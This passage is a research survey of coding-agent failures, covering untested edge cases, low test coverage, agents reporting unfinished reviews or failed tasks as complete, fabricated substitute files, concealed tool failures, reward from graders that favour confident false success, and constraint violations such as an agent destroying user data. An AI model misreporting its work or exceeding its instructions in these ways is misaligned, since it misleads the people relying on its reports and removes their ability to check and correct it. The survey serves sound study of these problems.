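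Checking every acceptance criterion seems to have helped. On the same stage of the same feature, agents whose checks exercised all the criteria passed 50.4% of the time, compared with 38.5% for agents that exercised only some. More capable agents may also be more thorough, so the extra checks may not have caused the 12-point difference. Agents that exercised every criterion still failed 45% of the time. About 62% of those failures followed an earlier failure that the agent had not noticed, and its tests for the new stage might not have covered the older fault.

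Wang, Wu and colleagues examined 239 failures that could not be attributed to an earlier stage. In all of them, the agent's checks exercised every criterion and its last test passed. Wrong logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these failures, and a missed case or partial implementation for 24.3%. The 24.3% is not an estimate of how often agents omit things in general, because the group excludes every stage in which the agent's checks skipped a criterion, where one would most expect to find a forgotten requirement.

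Some of the missed behaviour was not in the specifications. Wang, Wu and colleagues sampled 60 cases where the agent's passing tests conflicted with the hidden ones, and examined the first expectation that the code failed to meet in each. The specifications stated 34 of these explicitly and implied another 12. The remaining 14 followed only from the existing code, so a stricter reading of the specifications would not have caught them, though it might have caught the 34 that were stated explicitly.

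In 236 of the 1,304 stages that failed the tests of new behaviour, the hidden tests did not compile. The agent's code caused 228 of these failures, mostly through missing names, mismatched types or duplicate definitions. About three quarters of the missing names appeared in the current specification or an earlier one. A missing name can mean that the agent never wrote the function or that it wrote it under another name, so these compile failures also mix omissions with errors.

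*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compares runs in which agents could see the human-written tests for earlier requests with runs in which they could not. The visible tests helped agents preserve existing behaviour and also showed them names and conventions that the next request relied on. An agent with access to such tests may therefore avoid an interface error without understanding the specification any better.

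### How much new code the tests run

Coding agents usually submit work to real projects as pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers can review before merging. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five agents, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of those that changed the program itself, 49.6% also changed tests.

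Dipongkor and colleagues measured the share of new executable lines that tests ran, using the merged pull requests whose projects they could build. They ran each project's full test suite. Where the agent had changed tests, they removed those changes and ran the suite again.

| Measure | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| New lines run by the project's existing tests | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Average coverage without the agent's tests, where it had changed tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
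| Average coverage with the agent's tests | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests with tests in which the agent's tests raised coverage | 35.9% | 22.5% |

The first row covers 213 Java and 1,664 Python pull requests. The other rows cover only those where the agent changed tests, 64 in Java and 605 in Python.

In Python, existing tests ran none of the new lines in 64.8% of pull requests, and the agents' own tests rarely made up for this. Of the pull requests where the agent's tests did not increase coverage, 74.8% added tests, but these ran code other than the lines the agent had just written. In Java, the lack of an increase was often harmless, because existing tests already ran every new line in 42.2% of those cases.

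The agents' Java tests raised coverage most for new features, from an average of 39.7% to 87.0%, although these averages come from only 17 pull requests. For new features in Python, average coverage rose from 18.3% to 31.3%.

Edge cases appear in these data mainly through error handling, the code that decides what happens when an operation fails. In the refund service, this might be the code that runs when the mail server refuses a confirmation email. In Java, tests never ran 86.0% of the new lines in error-catching blocks, compared with 16.1% of the new lines that assign a value, though the sample contains only 43 error-catching lines. The gap was smaller in Python, where tests missed 81.0% of the 1,356 new error-catching lines and 63.1% of the new lines that assign a value.

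These figures measure untested edge cases. They leave out unhandled ones, for which there are no lines to count.

People may leave about as much of their code untested as AI agents do. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed signs of agent involvement with 95,759 that did not, all from the same 391 Java projects. In the 95 projects they could build, they detected no difference in how well tests covered the changes to the program. Developers had also worked on the agent-supported pull requests, and reviewers had accepted all of them, so the comparison does not show how well agents would test code on their own.

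For changes of similar size within the same project, agent-supported pull requests were more likely than those without agent support to add tests, with odds about 1.5 times as high, and less likely to modify or delete existing ones. When a requirement changes, an old test may keep passing without checking the new behaviour. If the shop lowers its approval limit from 500 to 300 dollars, a test with a 900-dollar refund will still pass whether or not the agent updates the code. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which coding agents could repair failing tests, but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour. The agents relied on test failures to guide their work, and these tests produced none.

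### Code and tests from the same reading

A common explanation for untested edge cases is that the agent writes the code and its tests from the same reading of the requirements. Suppose it reads requirement 6, on partial refunds, as "no single refund may exceed the price paid". It writes code that compares each refund with the price, and tests that an 80-dollar order allows a refund of 50 dollars and rejects one of 100. Both tests pass. But this reading doesn't cover repeated refunds, so neither the code nor the tests deal with a second 50-dollar refund, which would bring the total above the price.

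The chance that such a gap escapes the tests can be written as a product:

P(gap goes undetected) = P(code misses the case) × P(tests miss the case, given that the code does)

If an agent's code misses 10% of cases, and someone else independently writes tests that also miss 10%, both miss only 1% of cases. If the agent writes the tests itself from the same reading of the requirements, they could miss nearly all of the cases that its code misses. The same applies to rules the agent misreads, such as the one on rounding refunds.

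The 239 failures in FeatureArc fit this explanation. They make up 18% of the stages that failed the tests of new behaviour, and in each one the agent's code passed the agent's own last test but failed the hidden ones. But FeatureArc counts wrong logic and misread specifications together, so the share caused by misreading is unknown. An agent can also understand a rule correctly and choose a test input that fails to expose a mistake in the code. In Zeng and colleagues' study, agents' own tests had a 93% pass rate, against 60% for adapted human tests. This result is similarly ambiguous, because an agent that keeps repairing its code until its tests pass will have a high pass rate whatever the tests leave out.

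A shared blind spot cannot explain why tests ran less than a fifth of the lines that catch errors in either language, because an agent that writes such code has already thought of the case. The tests may be missing because a failure is harder to set up than a success. To test the refused email, for instance, the agent would need a substitute mail server that refuses messages. Python tests that run none of the agent's new lines are also hard to explain by a misread requirement, since any test of the new behaviour should run at least some of them.

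In FeatureArc, nearly a third of stages had checks that did not exercise every acceptance criterion, even though the criteria were written down. The agent may have misread some of these criteria, or it may have built the behaviour without testing it. In the 321 stages where an agent dismissed a failing test, the failure indicated a possible problem, but the agent seldom investigated it.

A shared reading of the requirements therefore probably explains some undetected gaps, but the studies do not show how many. Researchers could measure this by having one agent write the code and another write tests from the same requirements before seeing that code, then comparing the result with that of a single agent doing both. Zeng and colleagues' two-agent workflow was similar, but its tester started from the finished code and could have adopted the developer's reading.

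## Transcripts compared with final reports: unfinished work presented as finished

An agent that leaves out part of the work can still report the omission. Suppose two agents each build the same refund service for a different shop, and both leave out the step that holds refunds above 500 dollars for a manager's approval. One agent ends its report with "Refunds above 500 dollars do not wait for a manager yet", so the shop can delay the launch, ask for the missing step or have a manager check large refunds by hand. The other agent ends with "The refund service is complete". That shop has no reason to take any of these precautions and may discover the omission only when it checks its accounts.

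*Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) scores a system's answers separately from its disclosure that they are incomplete. It tests systems that answer questions while access rules hide some of the evidence. In a due diligence scenario, two baseline systems both scored 0.583 out of 1 for their answers. One worked without the hidden evidence but gave no warning, presenting an incomplete answer as complete every time, while the other added a warning and never did this. The benchmark also scores whether a warning describes what is missing and which claims are affected, because a vague caveat gives the reader little to act on.

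### OverclaimBench: what agents read and what they reported

To check an agent's final report against its work, researchers need the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, commands and results. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) makes this comparison for agents that review files. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks, each of which requires a one-page brief. The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files.

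| Task | Files scored | Planted defects | Share of the smallest context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | 3.5% |
| Review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 | 10.7% |
| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | 20.0% |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | 76.2% |
| Sprint planning from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 | 26.7% |

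The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. The last column uses the smallest window among the eight proprietary models, so lack of room does not explain why those models skipped files. Smyth and colleagues could not rule out that explanation for the four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

The proprietary models ran in their makers' own harnesses, and the open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. That makes 1,140 runs.

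A file counted as touched if at least one line found in no other file reached the agent through a tool, for example in the output of a search. Seeing the file's name was not enough. If the agent had handed part of the job to subagents (further agents that it starts itself), their reading counted too. Runs that left at least one file untouched fell into three classes:

- **Admission:** the report discloses that the review was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, gave that number, and described 113 unread proofs as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".
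- **Omission:** the report doesn't mention the gap, but doesn't claim a full reading either. (The word refers here to a missing disclosure, not to missing software.) GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, and did not mention the 85 it had never opened.
- **Explicit overclaim:** the report claims a full reading that did not happen. Claude Sonnet 5 reported reading all 240 proofs in full after touching one.

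Smyth and colleagues count both omissions and explicit overclaims as misleading. Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%), and 80.4% of those runs ended with a misleading report.

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Explicit overclaims, share of incomplete runs | Omissions, share of incomplete runs | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
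| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
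| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 misled about equally often. Fable 5 nearly always did so by making a false claim, while Grok usually did so by leaving out any mention of the unfinished work.

An agent's claim of a complete review was poor evidence that it had touched every file. Agents made this claim falsely in 409 runs and touched every file in only 366. Even if they had claimed a complete review in all 366, more than half of the claims would have been false.

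The rule for touching a file is lenient, since an agent can meet it by reading only part of the file. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol touched all 240 proofs but read only 57% of their lines, and its claim to have read them all did not count as an overclaim.

In another respect, the classification is strict. An agent can reasonably plan a sprint by searching the backlog for urgent items instead of opening all 519 files. But if its report doesn't mention the unopened files, it counts as misleading, even though some readers would not have expected the agent to read them all. Explicit overclaims, which occurred in 52.8% of incomplete runs, are much harder to excuse.

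### Defects behind the false claims

The planted defects show whether the unread files mattered. Before the runs, Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect and stopped reporting it once they repaired it.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Every file touched | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Omission | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Explicit overclaim | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
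| Admission | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. In their discussion, Smyth and colleagues describe this as a difference in the chance of missing at least one defect in a run, but the figures are based on counts of individual defects.

The misses mostly reflect how much the agents read and were not caused by the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot.

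In one release check, Opus 5 stated that it had read all 221 files, "not a sample", but it had left 46 unopened, including one that contained the defect it missed. Someone relying on this report to decide whether to release the software would have had no reason to check the unopened files.

### Requiring and forbidding subagents

Agents might claim to have done more than they did because the job is too long for one agent. Smyth and colleagues tested this explanation on six Claude and GPT models. In 600 runs they instructed the agent to give substantial parts of the review to subagents, and in another 600 they forbade delegation. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it.

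| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that left a file untouched | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, share of these runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, share of all 600 runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty. Across all runs, however, misleading reports became rarer because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The number of runs in which the agent admitted that its review was incomplete fell from 66 to 12.

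Most of that change came from the Claude models. Their incomplete reviews were misleading 65% of the time without subagents and 88% of the time with them, while the GPT models' rate had little room to rise, going from 95% to 98%. The subagents may have completed the reviews in which a single agent would have noticed and admitted a gap, leaving mainly those in which no agent noticed the gap, so the change does not necessarily mean that delegation makes an agent less candid.

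### From reviewing files to building software

OverclaimBench tests agents on reviewing files, and a transcript can show whether the agent received a file. It is harder to check a claim that an agent "handled partial refunds", and an agent that builds something also has test results to report. The benchmark's prompts also asked agents to describe the scope of their review. In ordinary coding work, where nobody asks for this, agents might make fewer explicit false claims and leave more gaps unmentioned.

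The rates also depend on how Smyth and colleagues made the tasks. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. They also chose large, nested sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates describe demanding reviews rather than agents' work in general.

Smyth and colleagues used a model, Claude Opus 4.8, to classify the reports of incomplete runs. It received the list of untouched files, so it only had to judge the wording. When it classified each report eight times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the runs. Most of the remaining disagreement was over whether a report was an omission or an explicit overclaim. The repeated classifications show that the model was consistent, but not that people would have agreed with it.

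In a small check on building tasks, *AgentSWE* compared builders' final reports with the recorded actions, the delivered files and the feedback the builders had received. These records contradicted nine reports, all claiming completion, and none of the 21 in which builders admitted partial completion or failure. In four of the nine, the builder vouched for code that it had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, described what its program produced on two example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version the model had run.

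False claims also occur outside benchmarks. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false claim in 37% of 435 reports from real sessions.

### Claims of success after a failed task

OverclaimBench does not measure the quality of the finished brief. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) instead started from failed tasks and checked agents' claims against the final state of the environment. For example, if an agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, the simulated shop's database shows whether that is true.

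Most of the data come from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 conversations. In 36% of the failures, the agent's closing message reported an action that had not happened. In 44% the agent acknowledged that it could not finish, and the rest were ambiguous. The share of failures with false reports ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, the Qwen agent tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

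False success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently. That fits the idea that agents are less likely to claim success when somebody can check. However, the evidence comes from a single domain with 15 cases of false success, and that domain may differ from the others in other ways.

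Advani also used AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and music, and finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. Of 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent recorded "success" in 75.8%. The runs used GPT-4-era models, and the figure excludes two agent designs that always record success. Many of these false successes look like omission errors, in which the agent looked up information, such as a list of payment cards, but never made the call that would have changed anything.

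Language models were poor at spotting such cases. Advani tried five as judges of the customer-service transcripts, with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of true from false success. The judges also rated confident false claims as more successful than honest admissions of failure. A much simpler program, trained on labelled examples to recognise typical wording, scored 0.83 on tasks that were not in its training data.

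### Tasks with an obstacle

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on 11 models from 2025 on tasks with broken tools, missing files or unhelpful material. There were 200 tasks, and an honest agent would report the problem it met.

| Obstacle | Runs that did not report it, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The tools for reading files do not work | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
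| The file lacks the necessary information | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file is unreadable, and a similar one lies next to it | 53.6% (answered from the other file) | 2.5–90% |
| There is no tool to download a file | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

When the file to download did not exist, agents wrote a substitute and presented it as the real one in 45% of runs. Guo and colleagues counted a substitute as honest if it contained any hint that it was artificial. An undisclosed substitute misleads in the same way as the refund service's `send_confirmation` stub.

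The instructions affected these rates. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which made it hard to report a problem like "I could not open the file". Removing that requirement reduced unreported failures by 22.5 to 40 percentage points in the three models tested. Telling the same models not to guess and to report problems reduced concealment by 33 to 48 points, but concealment still occurred in 25% to 50% of runs.

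### What system cards measure

A laboratory describes its tests of a new model in a system card, and several cards from 2026 covered models' claims to have finished their work. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company looks for in coding traffic.

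Some reported figures show large improvements. Digital Applied (2026), a website that analysed the card for Claude Fable 5, cites a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, also mentions far fewer misleading claims by the model about its own actions.

Yet in OverclaimBench, 40 of Fable 5's 100 reviews ended in a misleading report. Both results can be right, because summarising code and reviewing hundreds of files are different tasks. But a low rate on a laboratory's own test does not guarantee a low rate on longer work.

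Other honesty measures in the cards test different behavior. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its recent models, but the pressure there was an instruction to assert claims the model knew to be false. OverclaimBench did not ask agents to mislead anyone.

### Proposed causes

If the grader that scores a model's answers during training sees only the final message, a convincing report of unfinished work can score as well as finished work, and an honest admission may score worse. Smyth and colleagues cite studies in which assertive answers seemed more factual to human raters, and in which training on human feedback increased models' persuasiveness more than their correctness. Advani's judges had the same weakness, so a model used as a grader could also reward false claims.

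The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful, according to Smyth and colleagues. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5, a later model than o3, for a file that did not exist, it reported the problem every time. But when the file existed and only the download tool was missing, it failed to report the problem in 72.5% of runs. The later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Training can evidently change the behaviour, but the improvement does not reliably carry over even to a very similar task.

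Smyth and colleagues did not test this cause, and they describe a second way training could produce the same result. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did what they reported, the scores would not have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only later, on longer jobs.

Evidence is mixed on whether false claims of completion are more common on harder tasks, as they should be if they arise because finishing the work takes a lot of effort. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found more cheating on its hardest tasks, according to Smyth and colleagues. Advani found the opposite in AppWorld, where false success made up 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest.

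In late 2023, before coding agents were common, users of GPT-4 complained that it had become "lazy" and replaced parts of the code with comments such as "rest of the code here". These comments at least showed users where code was missing. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and in January 2024 released a revised model that it said would reduce the problem.

Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which agents trained on short tasks stopped too early on longer ones, and in which agents left many of their allotted tool calls unused. Their own data also suggest that agents could have done more. In the main experiment, Opus 5 left files untouched in 61 of 100 runs. That fell to 28 when the prompt forbade subagents and told the model to do all of the work itself. Opus 5 had never used subagents in the main experiment, so the instruction may have prompted it to do more of the work rather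 than changed how it delegated.

Early stopping explains why an agent leaves work unfinished, but not why it reports that work as finished. The agent can still list what it skipped, as Opus 5 did in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs.

An agent that has opened hundreds of files may lose count and overestimate how many it has read. This could explain a handful of missed files, but hardly a claim to have read 240 proofs after opening one. Nor does it easily explain why agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

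Agents can also misdescribe a single document. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and reported that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The model may have recognised a familiar argument and described that instead of the proof it was given.

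**Unverified claims from subagents.** A main agent typically receives a subagent's summary, not everything the subagent read. If the summary claims too much, the main agent may repeat the claim. In its card for Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The rise in misleading reports among the Claude models' incomplete reviews fits this explanation. But when Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 chose for themselves whether to delegate, explicit overclaims were less common with subagents, appearing in 56% of incomplete reviews, compared with 74% without subagents.

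### Do models register the gap?

A false report does not show that a model intended to mislead. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent. Guo and colleagues use the word "deception", but their formal definition requires only that the report suggest success where the record shows failure.

In some cases the model had certainly received the relevant information. Guo and colleagues found logs in which an agent stated a specific dose after its own search had returned "Dose found: None". In *AgentSWE*, Qwen3.6 received feedback that none of the citations in its web-research program matched their sources. One round later, it reported that all of them could be traced to their sources.

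Models don't always act on the information they have. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents were much better at noticing tool faults that came with an error message than silently corrupted values, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. They missed the silent faults in 41% of trials and sometimes smoothed over the inconsistency in their reports.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents invented a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases after a tool had failed. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure. When it did, agents reported the failure, which suggests that they often invented answers because they had not inferred that the tool had failed. In Guo and colleagues' study, by contrast, agents often concealed failures even though the broken tools returned error messages.

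Examining the model's internal activity might settle more. The summary of the Mythos Preview card describes internal activity related to concealment during rule-breaking actions, even when the model's written reasoning showed no sign of concealment. That evidence concerns serious transgressions and may not apply to a routine message that a job is done.

The same behaviour often has more than one possible explanation. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), agents acting in simulated physical environments sometimes reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the state of the task, or they may have treated the success report as the normal way to end a run.

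## Records of real use: sessions, pull requests and missing security checks

Real projects rarely come with the list of requirements that a benchmark provides. Researchers who study real use therefore depend on someone noticing what is missing, such as a developer who complains to the agent, a maintainer who rejects its code, or an auditor who looks for missing protections.

### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

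*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 recorded sessions from 1,639 repositories. The developers had either saved their chat histories in public GitHub repositories or agreed to publish their logs. About 60% of the sessions took place in a code editor and the rest in command-line tools such as Claude Code.

GPT-5.4 read each session and recorded episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. It had to support each episode with quotations. In a second pass, the model discarded episodes that the quotations did not support, which left 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

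The model then sorted the episodes into seven classes. An episode can belong to more than one class, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | What the agent did | Share of episodes | Can it contain omissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer constraint violation | Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Yes, such as a required step that the agent skipped |
| Misread developer intent | Misinterpreted a request that left room for interpretation | 27.0% | Yes, such as a feature the developer meant but did not spell out |
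| Inaccurate self-reporting | Misreported the state of its own work | 22.6% | Yes, if the work it reported as done is missing |
| Faulty implementation | Wrote incorrect code | 17.8% | Only borderline cases, such as a missing check |
| Wrong project diagnosis | Misunderstood the existing code or the cause of a problem | 11.6% | Not directly |
| Self-initiated overreach | Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | No |
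| Operational execution error | Ran a faulty command | 2.9% | Not directly |

These classes describe how the agent departed from the developer's wishes, and each of the first three mixes missing work with other faults. An agent can violate a constraint by skipping a required step or by taking a forbidden action. In one episode of that class, the developer reported that an agent's changes to a cloud service had destroyed user data. In an episode of misread intent, a developer asked for pagination and got a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. The agent may have left out page buttons the developer wanted, or it may have chosen the wrong design.

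Even a clear omission can be classified as a different problem. One developer asked an agent to confirm that a task was completely finished, and the agent reported that all ten items were in place. When the developer tried to add an extra IP address, the program failed because its database had no column to store it. The model classified this episode as inaccurate self-reporting, the problem that OverclaimBench measures. In about 1,000 episodes, or 6% of the total, the agent both misreported its work and violated a constraint, for instance by reporting a condition as satisfied when a required file was missing. This count also includes constraints that the agent broke in ways other than omission.

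The second pass probably removed some real omissions. In 36% of the discarded episodes, or about 4,900, the alleged failure was that the agent had not carried out a task. The model discarded these because the agent might have done the work outside the visible chat. This rule excludes false claims of omission, but the number of true claims it also excluded is unknown.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes fell by about 0.8 per 100 user messages each month. Some of that decline may come from the growing use of command-line tools, where episodes are rarer (5 per 100 messages, compared with 13 in editors). In both editors and command-line tools, constraint violations and inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of all episodes, while wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty code shrank. Because episodes became rarer overall, the growing shares do not mean that agents broke instructions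 or misreported their work more often.

Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than it rewards following a developer's constraints or reporting honestly. They also stress that agents seldom fix problems unprompted: in 91.5% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent acted only after the developer objected. But the method partly guarantees this result, because the study counts an episode only if the developer pushed back. It would exclude a case where an agent noticed a missing feature and added it before anyone complained.

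### Why projects turn down agents' pull requests

Project maintainers sometimes say why they closed a pull request. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five agents, of which projects merged 71.5%, and classified a sample of 562 unmerged ones. Nobody had meaningfully reviewed 228 of these, 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed the project's automated builds or tests. Only 15 were incomplete, compared with 19 that were incorrect.

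Two other studies looked only at bug fixes. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, found that projects had rejected 46% of the fixes from four agents, and classified 306 of the rejections. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, classified 326 unmerged fixes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 353 rejections but sorts them only into visible technical failures, other reasons and unknown reasons.

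| Study | Rejections classified | Missing work counted separately | Missing work mixed with other faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 | 15 incomplete (2.7%) | 99 failed builds or tests (17.6%) |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 2 partial fixes (0.7%) | 17 incorrect or incomplete (5.6%) |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 | None | 50 incorrect or incomplete (15.3%) |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 353 | None | 126 visible technical failures (35.7%) |

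The figures in the third column could be low even if agents often leave work out, because they count only rejected pull requests. A maintainer may miss a gap and merge the pull request as it is, or spot it, ask the agent to add the missing piece, and then merge the result. Ehsani and colleagues also gave each rejection one primary reason, so an incomplete pull request that duplicated another would count as a duplicate.

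Abujadallah and colleagues found no clear reason for 151 of the 306 rejections they studied. The same was true of 59 of 92 rejections in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) and 67.9% of those in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026). Some of these unexplained rejections could be due to omissions that a maintainer noticed but did not describe.

The near-even split between incomplete and incorrect code in Ehsani and colleagues' sample resembles the results of the E2EDevBench failure analysis, but it is based on only 34 pull requests.

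### Maintainers and the changes that pass tests

To study what automated tests overlook, METR staff reviewed 15 changes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made to two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). Each change was made in response to a real request, and the agent could not see the tests that the project's programmers had written for that change.

None of the 15 was ready to merge. Four passed the programmers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own for major parts of the work, and three of the four had missing or substandard documentation. METR's staff also found inadequate tests in ten of the 11 other changes. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four that passed, compared with the average of 1.3 hours that the original programmers had spent on a whole task.

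Missing tests and documentation count as omissions by the standards of these two projects, but a small software team might not require either. The projects have hundreds of contributors and unusually strict rules, which METR's reviewers applied but did not set. However, missing tests were also common in the pull requests that Dipongkor and colleagues examined.

In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues that scores solutions with automated tests, and 265 of the changes had passed those tests.

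Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the models' changes that had passed the tests.

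That half is not a rate of omission, because the maintainers could also choose reasons such as poor code quality and damage to other code. Another reason, failure of core functionality, covered both solutions with bugs and ones that left the issue unsolved. METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common omission in the 2025 review, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. Missing tests therefore had no effect on the 2026 results, and stricter instructions would presumably have led to more rejections.

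The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor could usually revise the work. METR expects better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

### Security checks that nobody built

A missing security check is easy to overlook because the software still does everything its legitimate users want. Suppose the refund service never checks whether the person opening a refund request works for the shop. Staff can open requests as usual, and any test that logs in as staff will pass. The gap matters only when an outsider sends a request, and nobody at the shop has a reason to try sending one as an outsider.

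In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited applications made by vibe coding, which means describing an application to an agent and leaving the code to it. They collected 9,041 open-source applications built with Claude Code or Lovable, a platform that generates web applications from a user's descriptions. Agents had written at least 90% of the code in each. They then picked 200 at random from the 984 web applications running on the public internet.

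Two auditing agents each used two sets of security instructions, producing four reports on every application. After removing duplicates, Deng and colleagues had 2,125 possible vulnerabilities. Another agent traced each one through the code and tried to confirm it with a harmless request to the live site. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed the vulnerabilities that passed this check and kept 1,186. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one of these vulnerabilities, and the researchers rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities high or critical in severity.

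| Most common categories | Vulnerabilities | Applications affected | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64.0% | Missing or incomplete checks on what a user may do |
| Injection | 199 | 54.0% | Too little validation of input before it reaches a database or web page |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 51.5% | Missing or ineffective checks on who a user is |

One live platform for healthcare providers exposed a large amount of customer information because its access control was broken. Without the same audit of human-written applications, these figures cannot show whether agents leave out more checks than people do.

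The categories include both missing checks and checks that exist but fail. Deng and colleagues' analysis of how each vulnerability arose identifies some of the omissions. In 110 cases (9.3%), an agent had applied a protection in one place but not in others that needed it. One agent wrote a check that rejects requests without a key, then applied it to a new part of the application but left 11 older entry points open.

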